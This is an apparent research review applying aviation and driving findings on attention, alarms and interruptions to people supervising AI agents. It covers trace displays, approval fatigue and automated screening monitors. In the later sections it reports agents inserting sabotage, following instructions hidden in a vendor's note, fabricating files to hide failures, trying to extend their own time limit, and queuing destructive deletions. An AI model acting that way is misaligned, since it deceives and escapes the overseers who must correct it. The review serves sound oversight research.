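A beep came before every message, including the text ones, so the best format was a short sound followed by text. This suggests using sound to draw people's attention to the screen, where text explains the problem. The sound still has to be noticeable, since the crew of Flight 401 apparently did not hear a half-second chime.

Any signal that interrupts someone also creates a risk that they will not properly resume what they were doing. *Executive Control*, a textbook chapter on switching between tasks, describes a 1987 crash in Detroit. The pilots broke off their preparations for takeoff to handle an air traffic control request. When they resumed their checklist, they missed the step of setting the flaps, and more than 100 people died. Helleberg and Wickens cite a review of 107 incidents in which an interruption diverted a crew, who then typically failed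 to resume the original task. Communication was the distraction in 68 of them.

Even when people do return, switching takes time. According to the chapter, pilots lost more than a second when they switched between two simulated drones. That delay is worth accepting to catch a real emergency, but a monitoring system that interrupts every minute would impose it all day.

### Removing the display that holds attention

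An alert normally competes for attention with whatever the person is already looking at. Dehais, Causse and Tremblay tried removing that competition in their work on conflicts between people and automation. People supervised a ground robot and examined a target through its video feed. When the battery ran low, the robot started back to base on its own, and people absorbed in the target tended to struggle against it instead of finding out why it was returning. Briefly replacing the video with a message about the problem helped people shift their attention and accept the robot's return.

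The remedy both removed the picture and put an explanation exactly where the person was looking. The explanation alone might have produced much of the benefit. If so, designers could show a message at the point of gaze and leave the rest of the picture visible.

Removing information is also risky, for example when a computer blanks a flight display during a landing, even briefly. The computer would need to know what the operator was neglecting and that the operator could safely lose the current display for a moment. It would also need to control whatever was holding the operator's attention, so blanking a screen would not have helped the crew of Flight 401, who were absorbed in a light fitting.

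Research on interruptions suggests that blanking a display, which forces an immediate response, makes most sense for problems that can't wait. Sarter describes a 1999 study by McFarlane that compared ways of interrupting people during a continuous task. When people had to respond immediately, they dealt with the interruption promptly but made more errors on the original task than when they could negotiate the timing. When they could negotiate, they risked leaving the interruption too long.

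### Marking what changed

Someone who comes back to a display needs to find out what changed while they were away. Van der Kleij, Hueting and Schraagen (2018), in *Change detection support for supervisory controllers of highly automated systems*, tested an aid for this in a simulation of a ship whose position is held by computer. The display showed nine fluctuating numbers, such as wind strength, thruster power and distance from the intended position. When a number rose or fell by more than a set amount within five seconds, the aid put an arrow beside it to show the direction. The arrow stayed even if the number stopped changing.

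Twenty-two students each went through 12 scenarios, six with the aid. In half the scenarios, they worked on an unrelated task for about two minutes while the numbers changed, then returned to the display when a loud alarm sounded. In the other half, they watched the display until the alarm. After the alarm, they used a set of rules to choose one of six responses, from taking no action to detaching the ship. They rated their mental effort from 0 to 150 after each scenario.

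| Condition | Correct without aid | Correct with aid | Effort without aid | Effort with aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interrupted | 58% | 78% | 78.6 | 67.3 |
| Not interrupted | 80% | 70% | 49.6 | 52.7 |

The aid significantly improved accuracy after an interruption, by 20 percentage points, and reduced effort. Each student had only three scenarios per condition, so the improvement amounts to about 13 more correct responses out of 66. Correct responses after an interruption were also 2.5 seconds faster with the aid, but this difference was significant only on a one-sided test (p ≈ 0.09 two-sided).

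The aid did not help students who had been watching all along. They were less accurate with it, though the difference could be due to chance, and some complained that the arrows were annoying and distracting. An aid that appears only when someone has been away might therefore be better than one that is always on. Van der Kleij and colleagues suggest that eye movements could trigger it, because people scan more objects and look back at them more often when they are trying to catch up.

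Interrupted students with the aid still took 23.9 seconds to respond correctly, compared with 14.6 seconds for uninterrupted students without it. Van der Kleij and colleagues think this is because the arrows showed what had changed but didn't remind students what they had been doing. A reminder can help. In an experiment described in *Executive Control*, people worked through a list of numbers, alternately adding and subtracting 3. Switching between the two slowed them less when "+3" or "−3" appeared beside each number. A checklist could similarly mark the last completed step, which might have helped the crew in Detroit.

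The alarm brought every interrupted student back to the display, so the experiment tested how well they caught up, not whether the arrows would have drawn them back. An arrow beside the altitude would have helped the crew of Flight 401 only if one of them had looked at it.

### Highlighting chosen by software

Software that can identify the most important information can direct the operator to it. But operators may then look where the software points and search less everywhere else.

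Yeh, Wickens and colleagues ran experiments in which people searched simulated terrain for military targets. A cue on the display pointed to some of the targets, and people found those sooner. Occasionally, the same view also contained a more important target without a cue, such as a nuclear device. People were more likely to miss it when the cue directed them to something else, even though they had instructions to give it priority. They may have stopped searching once they found the cued target.

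A test that counts all events together could hide this harm. Suppose operators notice 60% of important events without highlighting, but with it they notice 90% of the highlighted events and 30% of the rest. If the software highlights nine out of ten important events, overall detection rises from 60% to 84%. But detection halves for the events the software misses, which are likely to include the ones its designers did not foresee. A fair test therefore has to include important events the software does not highlight. The air traffic controllers described earlier had a similar problem when their automated aid missed a conflict.

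Software could limit the harm by highlighting only what the operator doesn't already know. *Intelligent support for Human Oversight* (Klößner, Belo and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for someone supervising four delivery drones. The display shows eight pieces of information about each drone, including its speed, its battery level and whether its rotors work. That makes 32 icons, which is too many to watch at once.

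Their program uses reinforcement learning, which means it learns by trial and error which actions lead to the best score. It trains on a simulated user, whose gaze comes from a model trained on the eye movements of real people monitoring drones. At each step, the simulated user looks at one icon and learns its current value. The user's beliefs about the other icons stay the same, so they gradually become outdated.

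The program's score at each step is

R = −Σ (w × |actual value − believed value|) − H × (number of highlights)

The sum covers all 32 icons. The weight w reflects how important an icon is, and H is the penalty for each highlight. A rotor's status has a weight of 100, distance to the destination has a weight of 1, and H is 500.

For example, suppose a rotor fails, so its value drops from 1 to 0 while the user still believes it is 1. The program loses 100 points at each step until the user looks at the icon. Highlighting the icon costs another 500 points per step. If q is the chance that the user looks at the icon on any step without a highlight, and p is the chance with one, the program does better by highlighting only if

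600/p < 100/q, or p > 6q

This treats later steps as equally important and ignores any effect on the other icons. If the user looks at all 32 icons equally often, q is about 3%, so the highlight has to raise the chance of a look to at least 19%. The program's behavior therefore depends heavily on how well the gaze model predicts people's responses to highlights. The program will leave important faults unmarked if the model underestimates the effect of a highlight, and will highlight too much if the model overestimates it.

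In one simulation, a drone encountered dangerous wind just as its failed rotor recovered. The program highlighted the rotor and removed the highlight after the simulated user had looked at the wind speed and then at the rotor. Klößner and colleagues argue that a simple rule, such as highlighting every critical event for five seconds, might have drawn too much attention to the wind and led the user to miss the rotor's recovery. But they also found cases in which their program probably should have highlighted something and didn't.

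These are early results from a simulation, and Klößner and colleagues had not yet tested how the highlights affect real people. The simulation also assumes that people know a value once they have looked at it. The 747 pilots who looked at the wrong mode label and did nothing show why that assumption is risky. If a supervisor looked at a failed rotor's icon without taking it in, a program built on this assumption could remove the highlight too soon.

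### How often is an alarm real?

The cost of a signal also depends on how often it is false. Suppose a monitor checks a system for a fault that is present in 1 of every 1,000 checks. The monitor detects 95% of faults but also gives a false alarm on 5% of the checks where nothing is wrong. In 100,000 checks, the results would be:

| | Checks | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Fault present | 100 | 95 |
| No fault | 99,900 | 4,995 |
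| Total | 100,000 | 5,090 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms are real, so an operator who responds to every alarm will find nothing wrong about 98% of the time. The monitor's 95% detection rate makes it look accurate, but working systems are so much more common than faulty ones that even a small false-alarm rate produces many more false alarms than real ones.

Making the alarm more salient doesn't change these numbers, but it makes each alarm harder to ignore, so operators are interrupted more often for the same number of faults. An operator who spends 10 seconds on each alarm spends about nine minutes on alarms for every real fault. Operators who want to finish their other work have good reason to start ignoring the alarm, and a louder one may only annoy them more.

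Detecting more faults hardly helps either. Even if the monitor caught all 100 faults, only about 2% of its alarms would be real. Reducing false alarms helps much more. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%. A designer can often achieve this by requiring stronger evidence before the alarm sounds, but the monitor will then miss more faults.

A likelihood alarm avoids some of this trade-off by showing the estimated likelihood of a failure, for example as possible, probable or certain. Sarter reports that under high workload, these alarms are better than on/off alarms at helping operators decide whether to interrupt their work.

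Suppose the monitor in the example can mark some of its warnings as strong, and these catch 70% of faults with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In 100,000 checks, it would give about 170 strong warnings, of which 70 (41%) would be real. The other 4,920 or so warnings would be weak, and only 25 of those (0.5%) would be real. The designer could use sound or vibration for the strong warnings and a quiet mark on the screen for the weak ones. This would interrupt the operator about 170 times instead of 5,090, but 25 real faults would get only a quiet mark, which a busy operator could easily miss.

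## What do experiments on supervising AI agents show?

People who supervise AI agents miss many of the agents' mistakes, even when checking is their only job. Better displays help them find information faster, but no experiment so far gives good evidence that a display helps them catch more errors. Some people also report looking only where the agent is working, which resembles attentional tunneling.

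Many agents that use websites, including OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use, have a split-panel interface. One panel describes the agent's plan and steps in text, while the other shows the browser as the agent clicks and types. The text and any saved screenshots make up the action trace, the displayed record of what the agent did and the reasons it gave.

Nobody can read a busy agent's whole trace as it appears. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements of coding agents that produced 34 to 47 tokens (word fragments) per second, whereas adults read about five. A minute of output therefore takes six to nine minutes to read. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), several software practitioners said they skip or give up on the agent's displayed reasoning because it takes too much time or attention. One worried that following it closely would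 make them "more of a maintainer of AI" than someone who benefits from it.

Developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) distinguished planning with an agent beforehand from monitoring it in real time, and they also reviewed its work afterward. Most of the experiments below test review, when the person has no time limit and nothing on the screen is moving.

### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

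The main evidence of tunneling comes from *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers built 16 websites, each containing one dark pattern, a design that manipulates users. One site, for example, had a pre-ticked box that shared the user's data. Twenty-two people each did eight tasks, such as buying a product, by themselves and supervised the AI agent Operator on the other eight. The researchers did not tell them that the study was about manipulation.

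Participants supervised Operator by watching a recording of it in a split-panel interface, which they could pause. Letting the recording continue counted as approving the agent's actions, and skipping it counted as disagreeing.

After each task, participants reported whether they had noticed any manipulation. They said no in 66% of cases when supervising the agent and 59% when working alone. Tang and colleagues attribute the difference to attentional tunneling. In interviews, four participants said they had focused only on the item the agent selected, so they overlooked manipulative claims about other products. Two others had checked only the browser tab the agent opened. Another said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones."

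The interviews are better evidence than the percentages. Each percentage is based on about 176 answers, and if those answers were independent, a gap of 7 points would arise by chance about 17% of the time. The answers also depend on what people remembered and recognized as manipulation, and the researchers did not track eye movements.

Another problem is that participants watching the recordings saw only what the agent displayed. They could not scroll down or open another tab, as a person browsing alone can. Some may have missed a manipulation because it never appeared on their screen, however widely they spread their attention.

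Looking only at the agent's choice counts as tunneling only if ignoring the other products does more harm than good. If the agent has found a suitable product, ignoring the others may be sensible. One participant's account suggests some harm. After accepting the agent's choice of trash bags, this person went back to the website, realized that the bags might be too small and said they would not have chosen them.

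Participants noticed fewer manipulations when supervising, but they avoided more of them. Tang and colleagues report that supervision made people less likely to fall for the manipulation in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their table shows that avoidance improved in 10 tasks and got worse in two. It stayed the same in the other four because everyone avoided the manipulation whether or not they were supervising.

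Much of the improvement came from Operator itself. In an earlier phase, it did the same tasks without a supervisor, avoiding the manipulation in 11 and stopping to ask the user in the other five. The table below shows people's avoidance rates, averaged across each set of tasks.

| What Operator did without a supervisor | Number of tasks | People avoided manipulation when alone | People avoided manipulation when supervising |
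|---|---|---|---|
| Avoided the manipulation | 11 | 90% | 98% |
| Stopped to ask the user | 5 | 33% | 54% |

In the first 11 tasks, a supervisor who let the recording play would probably have avoided the manipulation without noticing it. In the other five, supervisors had to make a decision, and they did better than people working alone. But when an agent stops to ask a question, it also alerts its supervisor to pay attention. Participants almost always examined the agent's actions when it asked for confirmation. Otherwise, they tended to accept its choices unless it did something visibly odd, such as agreeing to terms and conditions without scrolling through them.

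Participants complained about the layout. Eight described switching back and forth between the panels, and they often missed actions because the display changed so quickly. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice. Tang and colleagues recommend showing the agent's reasoning on the web page itself, with highlights and a compact timeline.

The proximity compatibility principle supports this recommendation, because a supervisor has to combine each action with the reason for it. But everyone in the experiment used the same layout, so the results can't show that a different layout would work better. Displaying a reason beside the agent's choice might even draw more attention to that choice and away from the rest of the page.

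### Preventing problems and correcting them

A supervised agent can do better because it runs into fewer problems or because its supervisor catches more of those that occur. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated these effects in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*. Forty-eight people used four strategies to supervise agents on live websites. The strategies differed in how they divided the work and how closely they involved the person.

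The choice of strategy more reliably affected how often people encountered problematic actions than whether they corrected them. Plan-based strategies were associated with fewer problematic actions, but they did not improve people's success in intervening to the same degree once such an action was visible.

Final results can improve even when supervisors get no better at catching problems. Suppose an agent takes a problematic action in 40 of every 100 tasks, and supervisors correct half of these, leaving 20. If better planning reduces problematic actions to 20 and supervisors still correct half, only 10 remain. A researcher who measured only the final results could easily credit the improvement to the supervisors' vigilance.

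Participants' accounts suggest that having the controls to intervene was not enough, because they also had to recognize when their judgment was needed while the agent was working. Planning can reduce how often this happens, but it can't help much with a problem nobody foresaw.

### Checking a trace after the agent has finished

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people use action traces, with 12 technology-company employees in each. The studies used Magentic-UI, a split-panel interface for an agent that browses the web. Its text panel lists the plan, each action and summaries of groups of actions, and the other panel shows the live browser and saved screenshots.

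In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. The agent had to put a pizza in an online shopping cart, list a website's tuna appetizer recipes, and compare the cost of an aquarium's annual passes and daily tickets for a family. The person and the agent together got the pizza wrong in one of nine completed attempts, the recipes in five of 10 and the aquarium prices in 10 of 12.

Some of these errors were visible to participants. In the failed pizza order, the text panel listed three items added to the cart, but the browser showed only two. The participant read the text and believed it. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer.

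Participants found the trace long and repetitive. Many checked only the final answer, or looked at the trace only if the answer seemed wrong. Others had doubts but did not act on them. One noticed that the agent was not using the official website but decided to trust it anyway.

The second study tested three ways of summarizing a finished trace: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text explaining the answer with links to the evidence, and a checklist showing which requirements the agent had met and what it had assumed. One such assumption was that a family buying a museum membership did not want to bring guests. Participants judged two wrong answers and one right answer with each type of summary, and they could always open the full trace.

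| Summary | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Text with links | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Checklist | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

When people accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because it shows a sensible sequence of steps but not whether the agent carried out each one correctly. For example, an agent can find a train fare by searching for the train and reading the price, but the price will be wrong if it searched for the wrong day.

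The checklist's advantage is uncertain because each summary came with different tasks, and the checklist's tasks may have been easier. Even if the tasks were equally hard, the difference between 39% and 65% could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.14, exact test treating every verdict as independent). Participants also took longer with the checklist, and they returned to the full trace more often because they had trouble following what the agent had done.

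In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the checklist with the full trace. Clicking a requirement or an assumption took the participant to the relevant text and screenshot, with the evidence highlighted. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace and screenshots. Half the answers were wrong. The researchers asked participants to spend about five minutes on each answer.

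| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts on all answers | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The published percentages and averages imply that people caught 13 wrong answers with each interface, though the paper does not report the count. The small gain in overall accuracy came entirely from the right answers, because people wrongly rejected two of them with the ordinary trace and none with the new interface.

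With 24 wrong answers per interface, the share of errors people caught would have had to rise from 54% to about 88% for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. The time saved is also uncertain, since its 95% interval includes zero. The increase in confidence when people accepted a wrong answer is slightly better supported, but the lower end of its interval is barely above zero.

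The checklist may have caused some of the false confidence. The researchers prepared it by hand but followed the agent's trace, even where the trace was wrong. If the agent incorrectly recorded that it had met a requirement, participants saw a green check mark. This was realistic, because software that builds a checklist from an agent's account would repeat the agent's mistakes. As in the military target experiments, the highlighting may also have discouraged people from looking further.

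The study may also have understated how much a better interface can help. Participants could use the web freely, and many checked the answer by doing the task themselves, which would work equally well with either interface. Several said they would not make this effort in everyday life, especially when little was at stake.

### The same information in a different layout

*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) reports a better-controlled comparison of displays. Eight people answered questions about traces of an AI agent doing research tasks, such as training an image classifier. They viewed one trace in AgentGUI, which visually separates kinds of action and shows on a timeline how long each activity took. They viewed another in the agent's standard dashboard. Both interfaces contained the same categories of information, and the researchers varied which one people used first.

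People took an average of 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 seconds with the dashboard (p = 0.023). They answered 93% of questions correctly with AgentGUI and 80% with the dashboard (p = 0.031). Without one score of 50%, the dashboard's average would have been about 84%. The time saved was significant for only two of the five types of question, those about how long activities took and which files the agent produced.

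The experiment shows that a trace's presentation affects how quickly people find information in it. But participants knew what they were looking for, and the researchers told them where to find it. They did not have to notice that the agent had done something wrong. The study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggests that searching faster may not help people catch more errors, because they also have to choose the right thing to check.

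### Hidden defects and eye tracking

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, used eye-tracking glasses to record where 36 people looked while they supervised a coding agent on six short programming tasks. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it failed an automatic check, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, it contained a defect that the checks did not catch. One billing program, for instance, ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The instructions warned participants that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

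Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5.

| What the participant did | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible but unrelated problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognize it | 5 |
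| Recognized the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In the five cases most like looking without seeing, participants had the evidence but did not recognize it. Displaying test results more prominently might have helped them. In 34 other cases, participants never ran a test that would have exposed the defect. The faulty code was in the editor the whole time, but they would have had to work out what was wrong with it. In the billing program, a good test was to enter a charge and an equal refund and check whether the balance came to zero.

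Eye movements did not reliably indicate whether people fixed a defect. Overall, participants made fewer fixations per minute when they fixed a defect (147) than when they did not (167). But the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and not the other made about seven more fixations per minute when they succeeded. The overall difference may therefore reflect differences between people who tended to find defects and people who did not, rather than a change in a person's gaze when they supervise well.

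These measures describe how much the eyes moved, not which panel or line of code people looked at, so they can't show whether people who missed a defect had looked at it. Everyone also used the same layout. Other research has come closer to measuring attention to particular areas. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) reports that most expert users of a coding interface were highly engaged with the panel showing the agent's trace, while two spent over half their time in the dialog panel, but this measured interaction rather than gaze. *GAZEAIDE* (Albarazi, Zakharov and colleagues, 2026) presents a research prototype that uses a webcam to estimate which parts of the code a developer looks at and for how long.

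Time on task was a better indicator than eye movements of whether participants fixed the silent defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on tasks in which they did not. When they fixed it, they also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Some of the extra time may have gone into making the repair.

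Expecting errors seemed to help participants catch them. After the first three tasks, participants saw which of their solutions had been wrong. They fixed 28% of silent defects before this feedback and 51% afterward. One participant said the results made them suspect a trap, so they checked more thoroughly. Participants were equally likely to make extra checks in both rounds, but they recognized the defect more often in the second. Practice could explain part of the improvement, but pilots in flight simulators also missed fewer outside events after their first surprise.

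A visible failure may also briefly make people more alert. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task that failed its checks, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The difference is just significant (p = 0.046), but the 11 cases come from six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

### Supervising several agents at once

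People often run several agents at once, so they also have to decide which one to look at. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers who regularly do this, most often with three agents. Ten arranged their windows so they could see every agent at a glance. Five of them placed two to four agents side by side, which made the windows so small that details were easy to miss. The other four developers gave each agent a full screen and had to switch screens to check on it.

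With all of these layouts, people often missed updates when they turned away from an agent, even briefly. They most often missed errors and requests for clarification, which needed an immediate response. One developer sometimes missed alerts when absorbed in a single agent's work, which sounds like tunneling. However, these findings are self-reported, and each person had chosen their own layout.

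Long and colleagues then built a dashboard that shows each agent's status on a card. When an agent needs help, its card turns yellow and blinks. They tested it with 16 developers, who completed short coding tasks 63% faster with the tool than without it. The developers also reported spending less effort tracking the agents and switching between them less. But they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. The tool also helped them plan the work and kept a log of each session, so how much the dashboard itself contributed is unknown.

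The dashboard makes it easier to notice that an agent is stuck, has a question or has finished, which are all expected events that software can detect. If an agent failed to detect a fault in its own code, it would also get a green card marked "completed", and the developer would still have to find the fault.

Long and colleagues cite an experiment that tested a more surprising event. More than 100 developers worked with a coding agent that inserted sabotage into its code, and 94% failed to detect it. When a monitor displayed explicit warnings, 56% still accepted the malicious code and reported that they "didn't dwell on" the alerts. Failing to detect sabotage and accepting it are slightly different outcomes, so the difference between these figures is only a rough measure of how much the warnings helped. Developers most often failed because they had barely reviewed the code.

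## Which aviation and driving findings apply to monitoring AI agents?

Findings about expectation, workload and trust in reliable automation probably apply to people who supervise AI agents. Findings about placing symbols over an outside view mostly don't apply, because these supervisors have no outside view. Researchers have tested very few of these predictions on rare, serious failures.

The argument for applying the older research has four premises:

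1. People who supervise agents have the same limits of attention as pilots and drivers.
2. Serious anomalies are rare and unexpected.
3. The supervisor has other work to do.
4. The interface makes one source of information dominate the rest.

If all four are true, supervisors should miss many serious anomalies, and the layout of the interface should affect how many.

### How well the premises fit current use

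Supervisors' attention is limited, and agents produce far more to read than a cockpit does. In September 2026, Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) report in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that the proof took one researcher and dozens of agents 11 days, and that the agents wrote about 6 billion tokens. At the reading speed of five tokens per second mentioned earlier, one person would need about 167 years of full-time work to read them all.

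In Anthropic's own account of the proof, people occasionally commented on priorities or encouraged the agents, but wrote no mathematics beyond a one-line statement of the theorem. A later team of 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours with no researcher steering it. Anthropic's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026) describes 16 agents working on shared code without active human intervention. The premise that supervisors have other work is therefore true, but it understates the problem in large teams, where nobody is watching the agents' displays at all. A proof suits this way of working because software can check every step, a check that most work lacks.

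Supervisors expect some anomalies but not others. They know that agents make mistakes, so they expect a failed test or a misread instruction, but not an attempt to delete a colleague's data. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study of agents in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh describe failure as an ordinary part of using agents. They add that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee because people become complacent. As agents improve, a larger share of the remaining failures will probably be ones that nobody is looking for.

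The premise about a dominant source of information only partly holds. An approval prompt is hard to overlook because the agent stops until the user answers, but it often leaves out what the user needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effects. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains.

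Someone who approves an agent's request in two seconds may be tunneling on other work, or may trust the agent because it has caused no trouble so far. The second case is closer to automation complacency than to attentional tunneling. The prompt itself isn't causing tunneling, because two seconds is not too long to attend to it.

### Approval fatigue

People who approve one request after another tend to stop paying attention to what they are approving, which is known as approval fatigue. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts. Some skipped review when short of time.

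Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. The high approval rate isn't proof of fatigue, because most requests are probably harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, which could mean they read plans more carefully or that plans more often need changing.

The same article describes an experiment that is much better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Each tester faced one surprise, as in the best aviation experiments, but the 1980 runway study had only eight pilots. With this many testers, the 95% interval for the detection rate is narrow, at about 12% to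 16%.

The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue may explain the decline, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Testers missed more than four-fifths of the commands even early on, so shorter sessions would solve only a small part of the problem. The testers were also working in an environment built for the study, and people might be more careful with their own files.

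Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modeled how fatigue could affect a person asked to review every action. In one version, the simulated reviewer makes no mistakes for the first 25 reviews. Reliability then falls by 2 percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. Sending all 125 actions to this reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending 64% of the actions let 42% of the dangerous ones through, because the reviewer was less tired when they arrived. This result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, and no people took part. Anthropic's testers were never close to perfect, so the model probably overstates what a rested reviewer would catch.

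Asking people to set rules in advance doesn't necessarily work better than asking them to approve each action. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people who approved actions individually accepted 96 of the 238 actions that went beyond the task (40%). In the initial sample, people who wrote permission policies beforehand blocked 25 percentage points less of this overreach (95% interval 10 to 40). Only 16 people in that sample wrote policies, but the interval excludes any benefit.

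Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue more broadly that human monitoring fails because "oversight degrades the overseer". People who stop doing a task, they argue, lose the skill they need to judge it. They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on user approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favor confident summaries that are easy to skim. The loop is plausible, but they present it as a risk, not a measured effect. Their evidence on lost skills comes largely from other uses of AI, such as essay writing, and from self-reports.

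### How supervising agents differs from flying or driving

An agent's serious mistakes often depend on what its actions mean in context. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni et al., 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the tool, and the file name looks innocent, so a supervisor could read the agent's whole request and find nothing wrong.

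This difference should make misses more common than they are for a jet on a runway, which a pilot recognizes at a glance. Moving displays closer together or making them brighter should also help less, because seeing the request isn't enough. The 747 pilots who looked at the wrong mode label and did nothing are a better comparison than the pilots who overlooked the jet.

A supervisor can usually pause an agent and replay its work, which reduces the expected harm. A driver has about two seconds to react to a falling box, whereas a programmer can often undo a bad edit the next day. But replay helps only if the supervisor has a reason to look back, and some actions can't be undone. Anthropic reports that one of its agents tried to stop processes across roughly 2,000 groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips.

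The evidence on head-up displays is of little direct use here because people supervising AI agents have no outside view. Designers can't use the advice to keep symbols 8 degrees from the flight path to decide where to put a panel of text, and they have no moving scene to link the symbols to. The closest equivalent to an outside view is the actual state of the files, accounts and servers that the agent is changing. Pilots with a realistic terrain display missed more of the hazards that the display left out. A detailed action trace might similarly discourage supervisors from checking the files directly, but nobody has tested this.

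The agent also writes much of what the supervisor reads, which should make the supervisor more likely to miss problems. Flight 401's altimeters measured air pressure, so they showed the descent regardless of what the crew believed, but an agent that misunderstands its task will probably repeat the misunderstanding in its summary. Mitchell and colleagues also cite research in which agents concealed failures, for example by fabricating files.

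An agent's own report of success can be weak evidence that a task went well. Suppose 10% of an agent's tasks go wrong, and it reports success after 95% of the good tasks and 90% of the bad ones. A report of success then lowers the chance that a task went wrong from 10% to about 9.5%. An independent test that passes 95% of the good tasks and 20% of the bad ones would lower it to about 2.3%.

Anthropic's engineers designed software to approve or block agents' actions. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that they removed the agent's own messages from what the software reads, so that the agent could not persuade it to make a bad decision. The software was worse at catching unauthorized actions in a test set when it also read those messages and the output of the agent's tools. People might also judge some actions better without the agent's explanation, but this is untested.

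Finally, software can screen an agent's actions before a person sees them, which leaves far fewer failures for the person to catch. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, Anthropic's software blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The monitor built by Hossain and colleagues detected 107 of 120 violations. In separate simulated runs, it cut the harmful actions that one agent carried out from 52 to 6, while the number of legitimate tasks completed fell from 104 to 100 out of 120.

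Screening is less reliable when the danger depends on what the user meant. Anthropic's software missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent went beyond its instructions (95% interval roughly 8% to 30%). In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the software detected the danger but misclassified the user as having consented.

Human review may add little protection after such a screen. Anthropic's software allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and testers rejected only 6 of those (5%), compared with 15% of the commands that the software blocked. Screening therefore weakens the case for relying on constant human attention, but it also gives more reason to expect that people will miss whatever gets past it.

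Since August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have used screening software by default, instead of asking the user to approve every action. They fall back to manual approval after the software repeatedly blocks actions.

### Can better design help people oversee agents?

Passi and Singh argue that a supervisor needs to know what the agent can do, see enough of what it is doing, control its behavior, and be able to intervene in time. Builders often provide only a way to intervene. Passi and Singh describe an automated research system from the company Sakana AI that tried to extend its own time limit when its experiments ran too long. A pause button would have helped only if the supervisor knew this was happening.

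Display layout mainly affects what the supervisor sees. It can't provide the expertise to recognize a bad method or the authority to stop an agent that a company depends on. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) likewise warns that poor design can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so. It proposes several layers of oversight. In a hospital, for example, a radiologist might correct one report while a developer tracks errors across thousands and a compliance officer enforces the rules.

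Someone in charge of dozens of agents would do better to track errors across many tasks than to read individual actions. This should work well for routine errors, which recur often enough to form a pattern. It is less useful for a serious failure that happens once, because there is no trend to see before the harm is done.

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked 12 people to check an AI system's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn the system's weaknesses and concentrate on those, or to focus on borderline grades. The resulting design advice includes making the overseer's role clear and the work meaningful. The workshops collected experiences and ideas but did not test whether the proposed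 interfaces helped people find errors. Concentrating on known weaknesses could also make people less likely to find new kinds of error.

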